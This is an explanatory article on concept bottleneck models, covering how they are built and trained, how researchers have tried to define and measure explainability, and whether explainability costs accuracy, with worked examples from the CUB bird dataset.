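# Measuring explainability in concept bottleneck models, and its trade-off with accuracy

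## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts a list of concepts from an input such as a photograph. Concepts are properties that people can name and check, such as "has a hooked beak". The model then predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so people can read the list to see why it answered "albatross". Most neural networks are black-box models, which compute the answer using many intermediate numbers that nobody has named.

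*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and set its standard form. Researchers were already recognising faces and animals from named attributes by 2009, but neural networks without that step later overtook these systems on accuracy. Interest has since returned. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers, of which two were from 2020 and 50 from 2025. The main appeal of these models is explainability, or interpretability, which most authors treat as the same property. Explainability has no agreed score, unlike accuracy, which can be measured by counting right answers. The possible substitutes for a score depend a good deal on how the models are built.

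### The birds

Researchers usually test concept bottleneck models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) gathered the photographs from Flickr and took 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups, from an online tool for identifying birds. Crowdworkers then labelled the photographs with these attributes, 15 of which describe belly colour.

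The labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or rufous (reddish-brown). Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species: if more than half the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112. As a result, the "true" concepts of a photograph describe the species and not the particular bird, so a juvenile, or a bird with its belly behind a branch, carries the same 112 labels as a typical adult of its species.

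Caltech warns on the CUB web page that some of the dataset's photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large image collection used to pretrain many networks, including Koh and colleagues'. A test photograph may therefore have been in the network's pretraining data.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

Let x denote the photograph, c its true concepts and y its species. The concept predictor, g, turns x into one score per concept. The label predictor, f, turns those scores into a score for each species. The whole model is f(g(x)). The bottleneck is the set of 112 concept scores passed from g to f, which is the only information f receives about the photograph.

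For g, Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3, a standard image network, with one layer resized to 112 outputs, one per concept. For f they used a single linear layer, which scores each species as a weighted sum of the concepts, with a separate set of weights for each species. Linear label predictors are popular because a reader can look up how much each concept counted, although this one has 22,400 weights (200 species times 112 concepts). In their other test case, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f was a small three-layer network.

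Training a concept bottleneck model requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the final answer. It also requires a loss, which is a number that increases as the model's predictions get further from the correct values. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training these models.

- **Independent.** g learns to predict concepts from photographs, while f learns to predict species from the true concepts. At test time f has to work with g's imperfect scores instead of the clean values from its training.
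- **Sequential.** g learns first and then stays fixed. f learns from g's actual outputs, so it can adapt to g's regular mistakes.
- **Joint.** g and f learn together, by minimising a single sum over the training examples:

label loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σⱼ concept loss(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label during training. As λ goes to 0, the model becomes a black box whose 112 intermediate values have no particular meaning. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Among the values that kept concept accuracy high, Koh and colleagues chose the one with the best task accuracy, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. Because the 0.01 multiplies a sum of losses over 112 concepts, the concepts together contribute about 1.1 times their average loss.

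Only joint training uses errors on the label to adjust g. This can change what a concept score responds to, if the change helps tell species apart. On CUB, the joint model got the species wrong on 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a comparable black box. All three bottleneck models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, or three to four of the 112 for an average photograph.

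### What passes through the bottleneck

The raw output of g for a concept is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts it into a probability, so logits of 0, 2 and 4 become 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98. A designer can pass f the logit, the probability (a soft concept) or the probability rounded to 0 or 1 (a hard concept). Rounding removes the difference between probabilities such as 0.55 and 0.99, which both become 1.

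When Koh and colleagues fed probabilities instead of logits to f in their joint bird model, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that squeezing the scores into the range 0 to 1 makes optimisation harder. Knab and colleagues found that most published models use continuous scores of some kind. But such scores can also carry information unrelated to the named concept, a problem known as leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even under sequential training.

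Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard" and "soft" to describe both how a CBM is trained and what values its concepts take, which can confuse readers. They reserve "hard CBM" for an independently trained model with binary concepts, and "soft CBM" for a jointly trained model with concepts expressed as probabilities.

### One prediction and one intervention

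Suppose a toy model uses three soft concepts to classify a photograph of a raven as one of two species. The two species come from *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), but the numbers are made up. Each contribution below is the concept's score times its weight.

| Concept | Score from g | Weight for raven | Weight for crow | Contribution to raven | Contribution to crow |
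|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.95 | 2 | 4 | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| Large body | 0.20 | 3 | −1 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Heavy beak | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 3.10 | 3.60 |

To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results. It gives crow 62%, but the bird is a raven. A birder looking at the table notices that "large body" has a score of only 0.20, although the bird is plainly large, and sets that score to 1. Raven now totals 5.50 and crow 2.80, so the model gives raven 94%.

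In an intervention like this, a person replaces a predicted concept with its correct value, and f predicts again. The model isn't retrained, and the other two scores stay the same.

If f takes logits, copying in a 1 does not correct a concept, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected whole groups of related concepts at a time, reasoning that a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate yes-or-no question for every colour. The corrections came from the dataset's labels and not from a birder, so the results are for an expert who never makes mistakes.

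An intervention changes a number inside the model, not anything in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee may predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the model's "swelling" score can improve the diagnosis even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that an intervention can also be a hint rather than a correction, as when a radiologist tells the model about a bone spur before it processes the x-ray. How reliably interventions improve the answer has to be tested empirically.

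### How much a concept reveals

Several proposed measures of explainability use information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. If the quantity's possible values have probabilities p, its entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the average reduction in the entropy of one quantity from learning the other.

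If a binary concept agrees with that fair binary label 75% of the time, whichever value the concept takes, knowing the concept reduces the label's entropy from 1 bit to −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits. The concept therefore carries about 0.19 bits of information about the label, well under half a bit, even though 75% is halfway between a coin toss and certainty. Agreement of 90% gives about 0.53 bits, and perfect agreement gives the full bit.

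Two hundred equally common species have an entropy of log₂ 200, about 7.6 bits. A hard concept can supply at most one bit, so a model that uses only hard concepts needs at least eight to tell all the species apart. A real-valued score can supply more than one bit.

A concept set is complete if the photograph adds no information about the label for someone who already knows the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information and the bar means "given". If a list of animal concepts leaves out "scales", a model limited to that list may fail to recognise reptiles, however good g and f are. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are normal, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.

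### Later designs

Much of the work since 2020 tries to get around an incomplete list of concepts or the cost of labelling. The most direct remedy is a side channel, a path by which information other than the named concepts reaches f. A hybrid model creates one by adding unnamed numbers to the bottleneck, which training can use in whatever way lowers the loss. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), such extra neurons made up for the missing concepts with information that helped to separate the classes. The drawback, as Koh and colleagues had already noted, is that a person can no longer cleanly correct one concept, since the side channel may also carry information about it.

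Concept embedding models, from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, still pass information to f only through named concepts, but they represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the photograph, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and uses both to compute a probability p. It then gives f the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, which is mostly the "absent" vector when p = 0.1. A person who knows that the concept is present can set p to 1, so that f receives only c⁺. To prepare f for such corrections, training randomly sets p to its true value in some fraction of cases. The vectors still depend on the photograph, so f can receive different numbers for two birds with the same corrected concept.

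Other designs do without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognising each class. They then discarded phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of the class names and near-duplicates. To score the remaining concepts, they used CLIP, a vision-language model that places pictures and text in one shared space. The closeness of a photograph to the phrase "red belly" in that space can replace a human label. They trained each concept neuron to follow CLIP's scores across the training photographs and dropped the neurons that did so poorly. For CUB, this left 211 concepts. Their label predictor is linear and sparse, with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses nearly the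 same questions, with GPT-4.

A language model may propose concepts that the image network cannot detect, so Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, found the concepts first and named them afterwards. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each CLIP vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. Each position in the list becomes a candidate concept, named with whichever of 20,000 common English words lies closest to it in CLIP's space. A linear f then predicts the class from these concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from a sparse autoencoder, but has a multimodal language model describe the images that most activate each candidate concept and draws the names from those descriptions.

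These differences affect how concept scores can be measured. With CUB, a score can be compared with human labels, though these are noisy. In Oikarinen and colleagues' model, it is compared with another network's output. Rao and colleagues name a concept only after their model has learned it.

The two-step design is still in use. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (November 2026) maps named concepts to classes with a linear layer, and adds training on marked image regions to make each concept's score depend on the part of the image that shows it.

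### What the design promises

Knab and colleagues list three advantages over a black box, and the toy raven example shows all of them. First, the table gives a readable reason for the wrong answer: black wings counted heavily towards crow, and the low score for size did little for raven. Second, the birder could correct one step without changing the rest. Third, a developer can use the table to locate the error. A score of 0.20 for "large body" on a photograph of a large bird points to g, which needs better training on size. If all three scores had been right and the answer had still been crow, the fault would have been in the weights of f.

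## What explainability means and what measuring it requires

Accuracy compares a model's predictions with the right answers, but people who ask for an explanation usually want something this comparison leaves out. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that they ask when the number a model was trained to improve does not match what they need from it in use. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the hospital records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would have taken that treatment away. A good accuracy score does not reveal this problem, but a person who can see how the model uses asthma might notice it.

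Explainability therefore often stands in for aims that nobody has managed to score, such as safety or fairness, which is part of why explainability is itself hard to score. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that some systems don't need to be explainable. A machine that sorts mail by postal code is one example, because its mistakes do little harm and people have tested it for years.

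### Following the calculation

Lipton found that authors were using "interpretable" for several different properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding how training behaves, for example by proving that it will always settle on the same solution. Lipton distinguished these properties from post-hoc explanations, which offer useful information about a prediction without showing how the model reached it, as when a diagnostic model points to a similar past patient.

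The label predictor in Koh and colleagues' bird model is decomposable, since each weight links a named attribute to a named species, but it is impractical to simulate in full. Scoring all 200 species by hand takes 22,400 multiplications, or about 31 hours at five seconds each. Scoring a single species takes about nine minutes. Oikarinen and colleagues' sparse label predictor, with 25 to 35 weights per class, cuts the time per species to two or three minutes. In both models, the reader has to start from the concept scores, because nobody can work through the image network that produces them.

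Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large one can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight on "black wings" in the bird model likewise depends on which other attributes the model includes.

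Lipton argues that a claim that a model is interpretable means little until its author defines the term. Ten years later, Espinosa Zarlenga similarly argues that nobody can quantify or refute the claim that leakage makes concept-based models uninterpretable without first defining interpretability.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that researchers often confuse the two. A text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce a convincing paragraph that is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case when a judge relies on it to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend.

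An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights are false in every case.

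The opposite mistake is to reject a faithful explanation because it looks wrong. If a model has learned nonsense from flawed data, a faithful explanation will show that nonsense. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that a person who looks only at the explanation cannot tell whether it or the model is at fault.

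Concept bottleneck models seem to be faithful by construction because, without a side channel, the concept scores alone determine the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating such built-in interpretability as a claim to test. For concept bottleneck models, the main doubt is whether the concept names describe what the scores respond to. A score of 0.95 for "black wings" affected the answer, but if it responds to something other than black wings, the score is faithful while its name is only plausible.

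Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because the labels record what a model should do, not what it did. Concept fidelity, the usual check on concept scores, relies on such labels. In CUB, every bird of a species has the same 112 labels, so a network could recognise the species first and then fill in the matching attributes. Its concept fidelity would be perfect, even though the explanation would reverse the order of its reasoning.

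Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) don't expect any explanation to be faithful for every input, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

### Understandable parts and an understandable mapping

A reader may understand the label predictor's inputs without understanding how it uses them, or the reverse. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes these two properties. A prediction is representation interpretable if the model derives it only from interpretable units of information, which in this paper are the named concepts. A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow the mapping from those units, and from any side channel, to the label. Examples of such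 a mapping are a linear layer and a short list of rules.

Their example is a model with named concepts, a linear label predictor and a side channel made of a single neuron. Suppose training stores the label itself in that neuron, and the linear layer ignores everything else. The mapping is easy to follow because the label is whatever the neuron holds. But the prediction doesn't use the concepts, so the model is functionally interpretable but not representation interpretable. Now suppose the neuron always holds the same dummy value, and a large neural network computes the label from the concepts. The model is then representation interpretable, because the prediction depends only on named concepts, but it isn't functionally interpretable, because the network's computation is too hard to follow.

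Making the label predictor easier to understand can make the model rely more on its side channel. For example, a label might be 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, a function known as XOR. The concepts fully determine the label, but no weighted sum of them gets all four cases right, so a model with a linear label predictor needs information from its side channel. A neural network could predict the label from the concepts alone, but the mapping would be opaque.

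Debot and Marra assume that the concepts do not leak. If they do, a score named "black wings" can act like the unnamed neuron, carrying information about more than black wings. They also let the user decide which functions count as interpretable. Their Sidechannel Independence Score therefore measures only representation interpretability, by comparing predictions with and without the side channel.

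### Twelve properties and 400 metrics

Nauta and colleagues treat explainability as twelve properties, in three groups, that researchers should measure separately.

| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true to the model |
| Content | Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
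| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It helps to answer "why not?" and "what if?" |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Its features, and the way they interact, are easy to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes accurate information about probability |
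| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe |
| User | Controllability | The user can interact with it or change it |

Correctness in this list is what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, and coherence is what they call plausibility. "Completeness" here describes an explanation, not a set of concepts. Some of the properties conflict. For example, printing every parameter of a network would be the most complete explanation possible, but also one of the least compact.

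Nauta and colleagues excluded the accuracy of the model's predictions from their list because it is a property of the model, not of the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga names three measures that researchers commonly use for concept-based models: accuracy (under the name "task fidelity"), concept fidelity and intervenability.

Each property can have many metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 400 metrics from 362 sources into 41 groups. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviews eleven surveys of such metrics and finds recurring problems. Researchers introduced metrics without saying which property they were meant to capture, used the same name for different formulas, and rarely discussed cases where two metrics disagreed.

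### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests experts on their actual work. For Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, this could mean comparing how well radiologists grade arthritis with and without the concept scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-written explanations as a baseline. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that researchers should judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research.

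Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which people without special training can often do. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would need to change for the model to give a different answer. In the toy example of the raven that the model took for a crow, the two totals are equal when the "large body" score is 0.325, so the answer would be to raise that score from 0.20 to just over 0.325. People can also compare two explanations and pick the better one, although this shows only which one they prefer.

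Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a proxy metric, such as the number of nonzero weights, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the type of model or the metric tracks interpretability. They also allow it for methods not yet ready for human testing and when such testing would be unethical.

Nauta and colleagues collected the arguments for evaluating explanations without user studies. User studies are slow and expensive, and their results are rarely comparable. Participants also favour simple explanations that match their expectations, even if a stranger explanation is closer to what the network did. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could rate. These arguments do not show that a given proxy works.

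Many researchers evaluate their explanation methods with neither user studies nor metrics. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five included a user study. According to the surveys from 2021 to 2025 that Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed, researchers still strongly favour computable proxies.

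### What an objective score should do

To be called "objective", a score should meet four reasonable requirements beyond being produced by a computer. Accuracy itself meets some of them only partly.

A measure of explainability should give different evaluators the same result for the same model. Completeness, a commonly used measure, does not meet this requirement. PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a tutorial for an open-source library of concept-based models, defines completeness as the model's performance divided by that of a black box. In its example, a model that decides whether a car should cross a junction scores 94.67% and the black box scores 97.58%, so completeness is 97.0%. An evaluator who trained a worse black box would get a higher figure for the same model.

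Scores should also be comparable across models and datasets. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). Comparing the two counts isn't enough, because one prototype can contain far more information than one feature. Accuracy has the same problem to a lesser degree, since 80% is more impressive with 200 bird species than with two.

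A good score must also predict what people can do. People should be better at predicting a higher-scoring model's outputs, or at finding its errors. Without this requirement, the average length of the concept names would qualify as a good measure of explainability, because everyone would get the same result and it would work for any model with named concepts.

Finally, it should be hard to raise the score without improving the explanations. Lipton gives the example of credit ratings, which borrowers can improve by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before, even though this doesn't make them any better at repaying a loan. Gipiškis and Kurasova want everyone who proposes a metric to state its "gaming risk". Their example is a test that blanks out the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's confidence falls. An explanation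 can score well by marking parts whose removal makes the image look unnatural, even if the model didn't rely on them.

A score can also be high for the wrong reason when nobody is trying to inflate it. The PyC tutorial averages its junction model's performance over four cases: no correction, each of two concepts corrected separately, and both corrected together. The average is 94.55%, which is high because the model already scored 94.67% with no correction. Performance fell to 94.31% with both concepts corrected, but the tutorial takes the average as a sign that corrections improve performance.

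### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that no computed score will ever measure explainability itself:

1. A model is explainable to the extent that some person succeeds at some task with the help of its explanations.
2. That success varies with the person and the task.
3. A score computed from a model and a dataset contains no information about the person or the task.
4. Such a score is therefore at most a proxy for explainability.

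Premise 1 fits simulatability well, but not faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example, people succeed at their task with false explanations. Faithfulness depends on whether an explanation matches the model's calculation, which a computer could in principle check without asking anyone. The sceptic can reply, correctly, that explainability requires more than faithfulness, since a printout of every parameter is perfectly faithful and explains nothing to most people. But faithfulness is still a part of explainability that researchers can study without human subjects.

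Good examples support Premise 2. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, note that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a clinician who must decide at the bedside has different needs from a scientist who has days to study a model. But variation alone does not rule out a common scale. If doctors and patients both did better with model A than with model B, a score could rank A above B for both groups. Lipton observes that human cognition limits how far people can differ over what counts as a reasonable amount of calculation. For example, nobody can follow a rule with a million conditions. The sceptic needs cases in which the ranking reverses, such as a technical vocabulary that helps doctors but confuses patients.

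### Writing the reader into the definition

One answer to premise 3, used in several recent definitions, is to declare the audience in advance and make it part of the score. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) compares two routes from an input to an answer. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates that output into the reader's terms. In the second, someone translates the input into the reader's terms and the reader works out the answer. The model is interpretable to that reader if both routes lead to the same answer for every input, a condition called inference equivariance, and partly interpretable if they agree for only some inputs. Inference equivariance is close to a mathematical version of forward simulation.

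Checking every input is impractical, since even 10-by-10 images with only black or white pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore check the concepts instead, so that one check covers all inputs with the same concept values. This greatly reduces the number of checks, but the 112 yes-or-no concepts in a model like Koh and colleagues' still allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations. The label predictor therefore also needs a simple structure, such as a few weights per class, so that a reader can predict its behaviour without a table of every case.

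*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, argues that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. The model must also discard irrelevant information, use concepts with the same meanings as the reader's, and have a form that the reader can reason about. In one example, a model that computes XOR from two inputs is interpretable to a researcher who can think in nonlinear functions, but not to a student who thinks only in weighted sums and so cannot reproduce the computation.

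*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) describes the reader as a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way to decide how well each word applies, and limited time or computing power. The paper derives three requirements from this description. The model must agree with the user about what the concepts mean, its output must not change unless the concepts do, and it must combine the concepts in ways the user can handle. Each requirement becomes a mathematical constraint, and the metric is how far a model violates it. For example, any change to an image that makes an apple look larger to the user must also raise the model's score for the concept "size", but it doesn't matter by how much.

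These definitions show that premise 3 is too strong, because a score can include a description of the reader. That description may still be wrong. The paper on symmetries assumes that the forms of reasoning available to the user are known. Until someone finds out what radiologists can follow, we may learn little about them from a score based on this assumption, even if the score is perfectly repeatable.

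A declared vocabulary has a similar weakness. Marconato and colleagues define interpretability as alignment between a model's representation and one particular person's concepts. They note that concept labels usually come from existing collections, and that an expert may attach a different meaning to a familiar name. Even if a model matches CUB's crowdsourced labels, what it labels "red" may therefore differ from what a birder calls red.

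### Validating a proxy

Even if a computed score is at most a proxy for explainability, as the sceptic concludes, researchers could validate it the way psychologists validate tests of arithmetic ability or anxiety, which also can't be observed directly. Psychologists write test questions, check whether repeated tests agree, and check whether the scores predict what they should.

Some have taken steps in this direction. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* is one example.

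In that 2020 work, researchers measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about the output of a mathematical formula and calculating the share of correct answers. To measure decomposability, they asked how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a given range. They aimed to learn a formula for interpretability from such answers and use it to find other formulas that people can understand.

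*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that many studies rely on questionnaires about users' satisfaction with explanations, which makes it hard to compare methods between studies. Hoffman and colleagues, whom it cites, tested whether nine questions about satisfaction were suitable for measuring it. But even a well-designed satisfaction scale can't show whether an explanation is true, because people can be satisfied with one that is plausible but false. It is better to validate a measure of explainability against how accurately users predict the model's output, ideally alongside a separate test of faithfulness.

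Researchers also validate a proxy only for the readers, tasks and models they test. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in this table could show which proxies work for which tasks, but filling each cell would require an experiment in a real application.

Nauta and colleagues see the greatest promise in including explanation metrics in a model's training objective. But this training may raise a metric's score in ways that did not occur in the models used to validate the metric. For example, short explanations may be easier to follow in ordinary models, but a model trained to give them can encode more hidden information in each concept score. Anyone who trains on a proxy therefore has to test it on people again, using the newly trained models.

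## When accuracy and explainability conflict

Papers on concept bottleneck models often mention a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Defining it requires a measure of explainability and a minimum score e on that measure. Let A(e) be the highest accuracy that any model can reach while scoring at least e. Raising e can only rule out models, so A(e) never rises. Accuracy and explainability conflict wherever A(e) falls, and the size of the drop is the accuracy given up for the extra explainability.

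One trained model gives only a point on or below the trade-off curve between accuracy and explainability. If a model with named concepts has low accuracy, explainability may require a large loss of accuracy on that task, or the model may be poorly trained.

### The second axis

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, draw such curves for CUB. Their measure is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each photograph and class, they take the absolute value of each concept's contribution (its score times its weight) and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. The NCC is the average of this count over all photographs and classes, so a lower NCC means a shorter explanation. In the toy raven example, the contributions to raven are 1.90, 0.60 and 0.60, and all three are needed. For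 crow, "black wings" contributes 3.80 of a total of 4.00, so one concept is enough. Averaging the two counts gives an NCC of 2 for that photograph.

Accuracy usually fell as the NCC fell. The exception was VLG-CBM, a 2024 design in which a language model proposes the concepts and an object detector marks them on the training images. It came close to black-box accuracy with an NCC of only 1.5. But when De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", it did about as well. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular species in advance and marks it only on photographs of those species, so a network that learns to detect "bird pizza" has more or less learned to detect the species. When De Santis and colleagues marked every concept on photographs of all the species instead, accuracy dropped and the usual trade-off with the NCC returned.

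The size of the trade-off depends on how explainability is measured. The "bird pizza" model is highly explainable according to NCC, with almost no trade-off, but it would score near zero on a measure of whether its concepts mean anything.

### The constraint argument

One argument for a trade-off works for any measure. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability and assume only that someone can sort models into interpretable and not interpretable. Let H be all the models under consideration, H_I the interpretable ones, and R(h) the probability that model h gets a new example wrong. Since H_I is part of H,

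min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

The best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, because the set of interpretable models, H_I, is a subset of the set of all models, H. The same is true of any subset of H, so this has little to do with interpretability. The two tie whenever H_I contains a model as accurate as the best in H.

With finite data, restricting the model to an interpretable class can reduce error. Training rarely finds the best model in a class, so a trained model's error has two parts: the error of the best model in the class (approximation error) and the extra error from picking a worse one (estimation error). A smaller class tends to have lower estimation error because it is easier to search with few examples. Suppose approximation and estimation error are 5% and 10% for the full class, and 8% and 4% for the smaller, interpretable class. The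 interpretable model then has a total error of 12%, against 15% for the unrestricted one. With a hundred times as much data, standard bounds suggest that estimation error would shrink to about a tenth, which would give the interpretable model an error of 8.4% and the unrestricted one 6%.

A concept bottleneck model is also trained on concept labels, 112 per photograph in CUB, which are not used to train an ordinary black box. If it is more accurate than the black box, the extra labels may be the reason.

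A restriction can also make training slower. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three "and" clauses joined by "or". Finding an accurate rule of this form is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, but it becomes tractable if the learner may return a much longer formula that is harder to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, reports that models that explicitly optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train, an "interpretability tax".

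### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Rudin criticizes, for example, a widely shared chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows learning methods becoming less accurate as they become more explainable. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

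The paper's best-known counterexample is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit default, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as well.

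Rudin also worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But being able to read the interpretable models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Fixing these improved performance significantly. The constraint argument does not account for such gains, because it applies only to models trained on the same data.

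Rudin attributes the ties to the Rashomon set, the many different models of nearly equal accuracy that a finite dataset usually allows. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) uses the same idea to define the trade-off, which exists only if none of the models whose error is within some margin ε of the best is interpretable. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a trade-off exists because only one of them regards a loss of two percentage points as negligible.

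The Rashomon argument suggests that a good interpretable model exists, but doesn't show how to find one. Rudin accepts that the search can be computationally hard and may need expert knowledge, but considers the effort worthwhile when the stakes are high.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two of them. Johansson and colleagues studied 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, and the best black box beat the main transparent model by less than 5% in accuracy on average. A study of real policy problems found no direct trade-off, but it also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

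The size of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability depends on which models count as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. If only decision trees and logistic regression count as interpretable, the gap to the best black box is between 0.015 and 0.042 on five of the datasets, and 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two, abbreviated CO and GE. If XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be interpretable, also counts, the gap on GE shrinks to 0.004.

 

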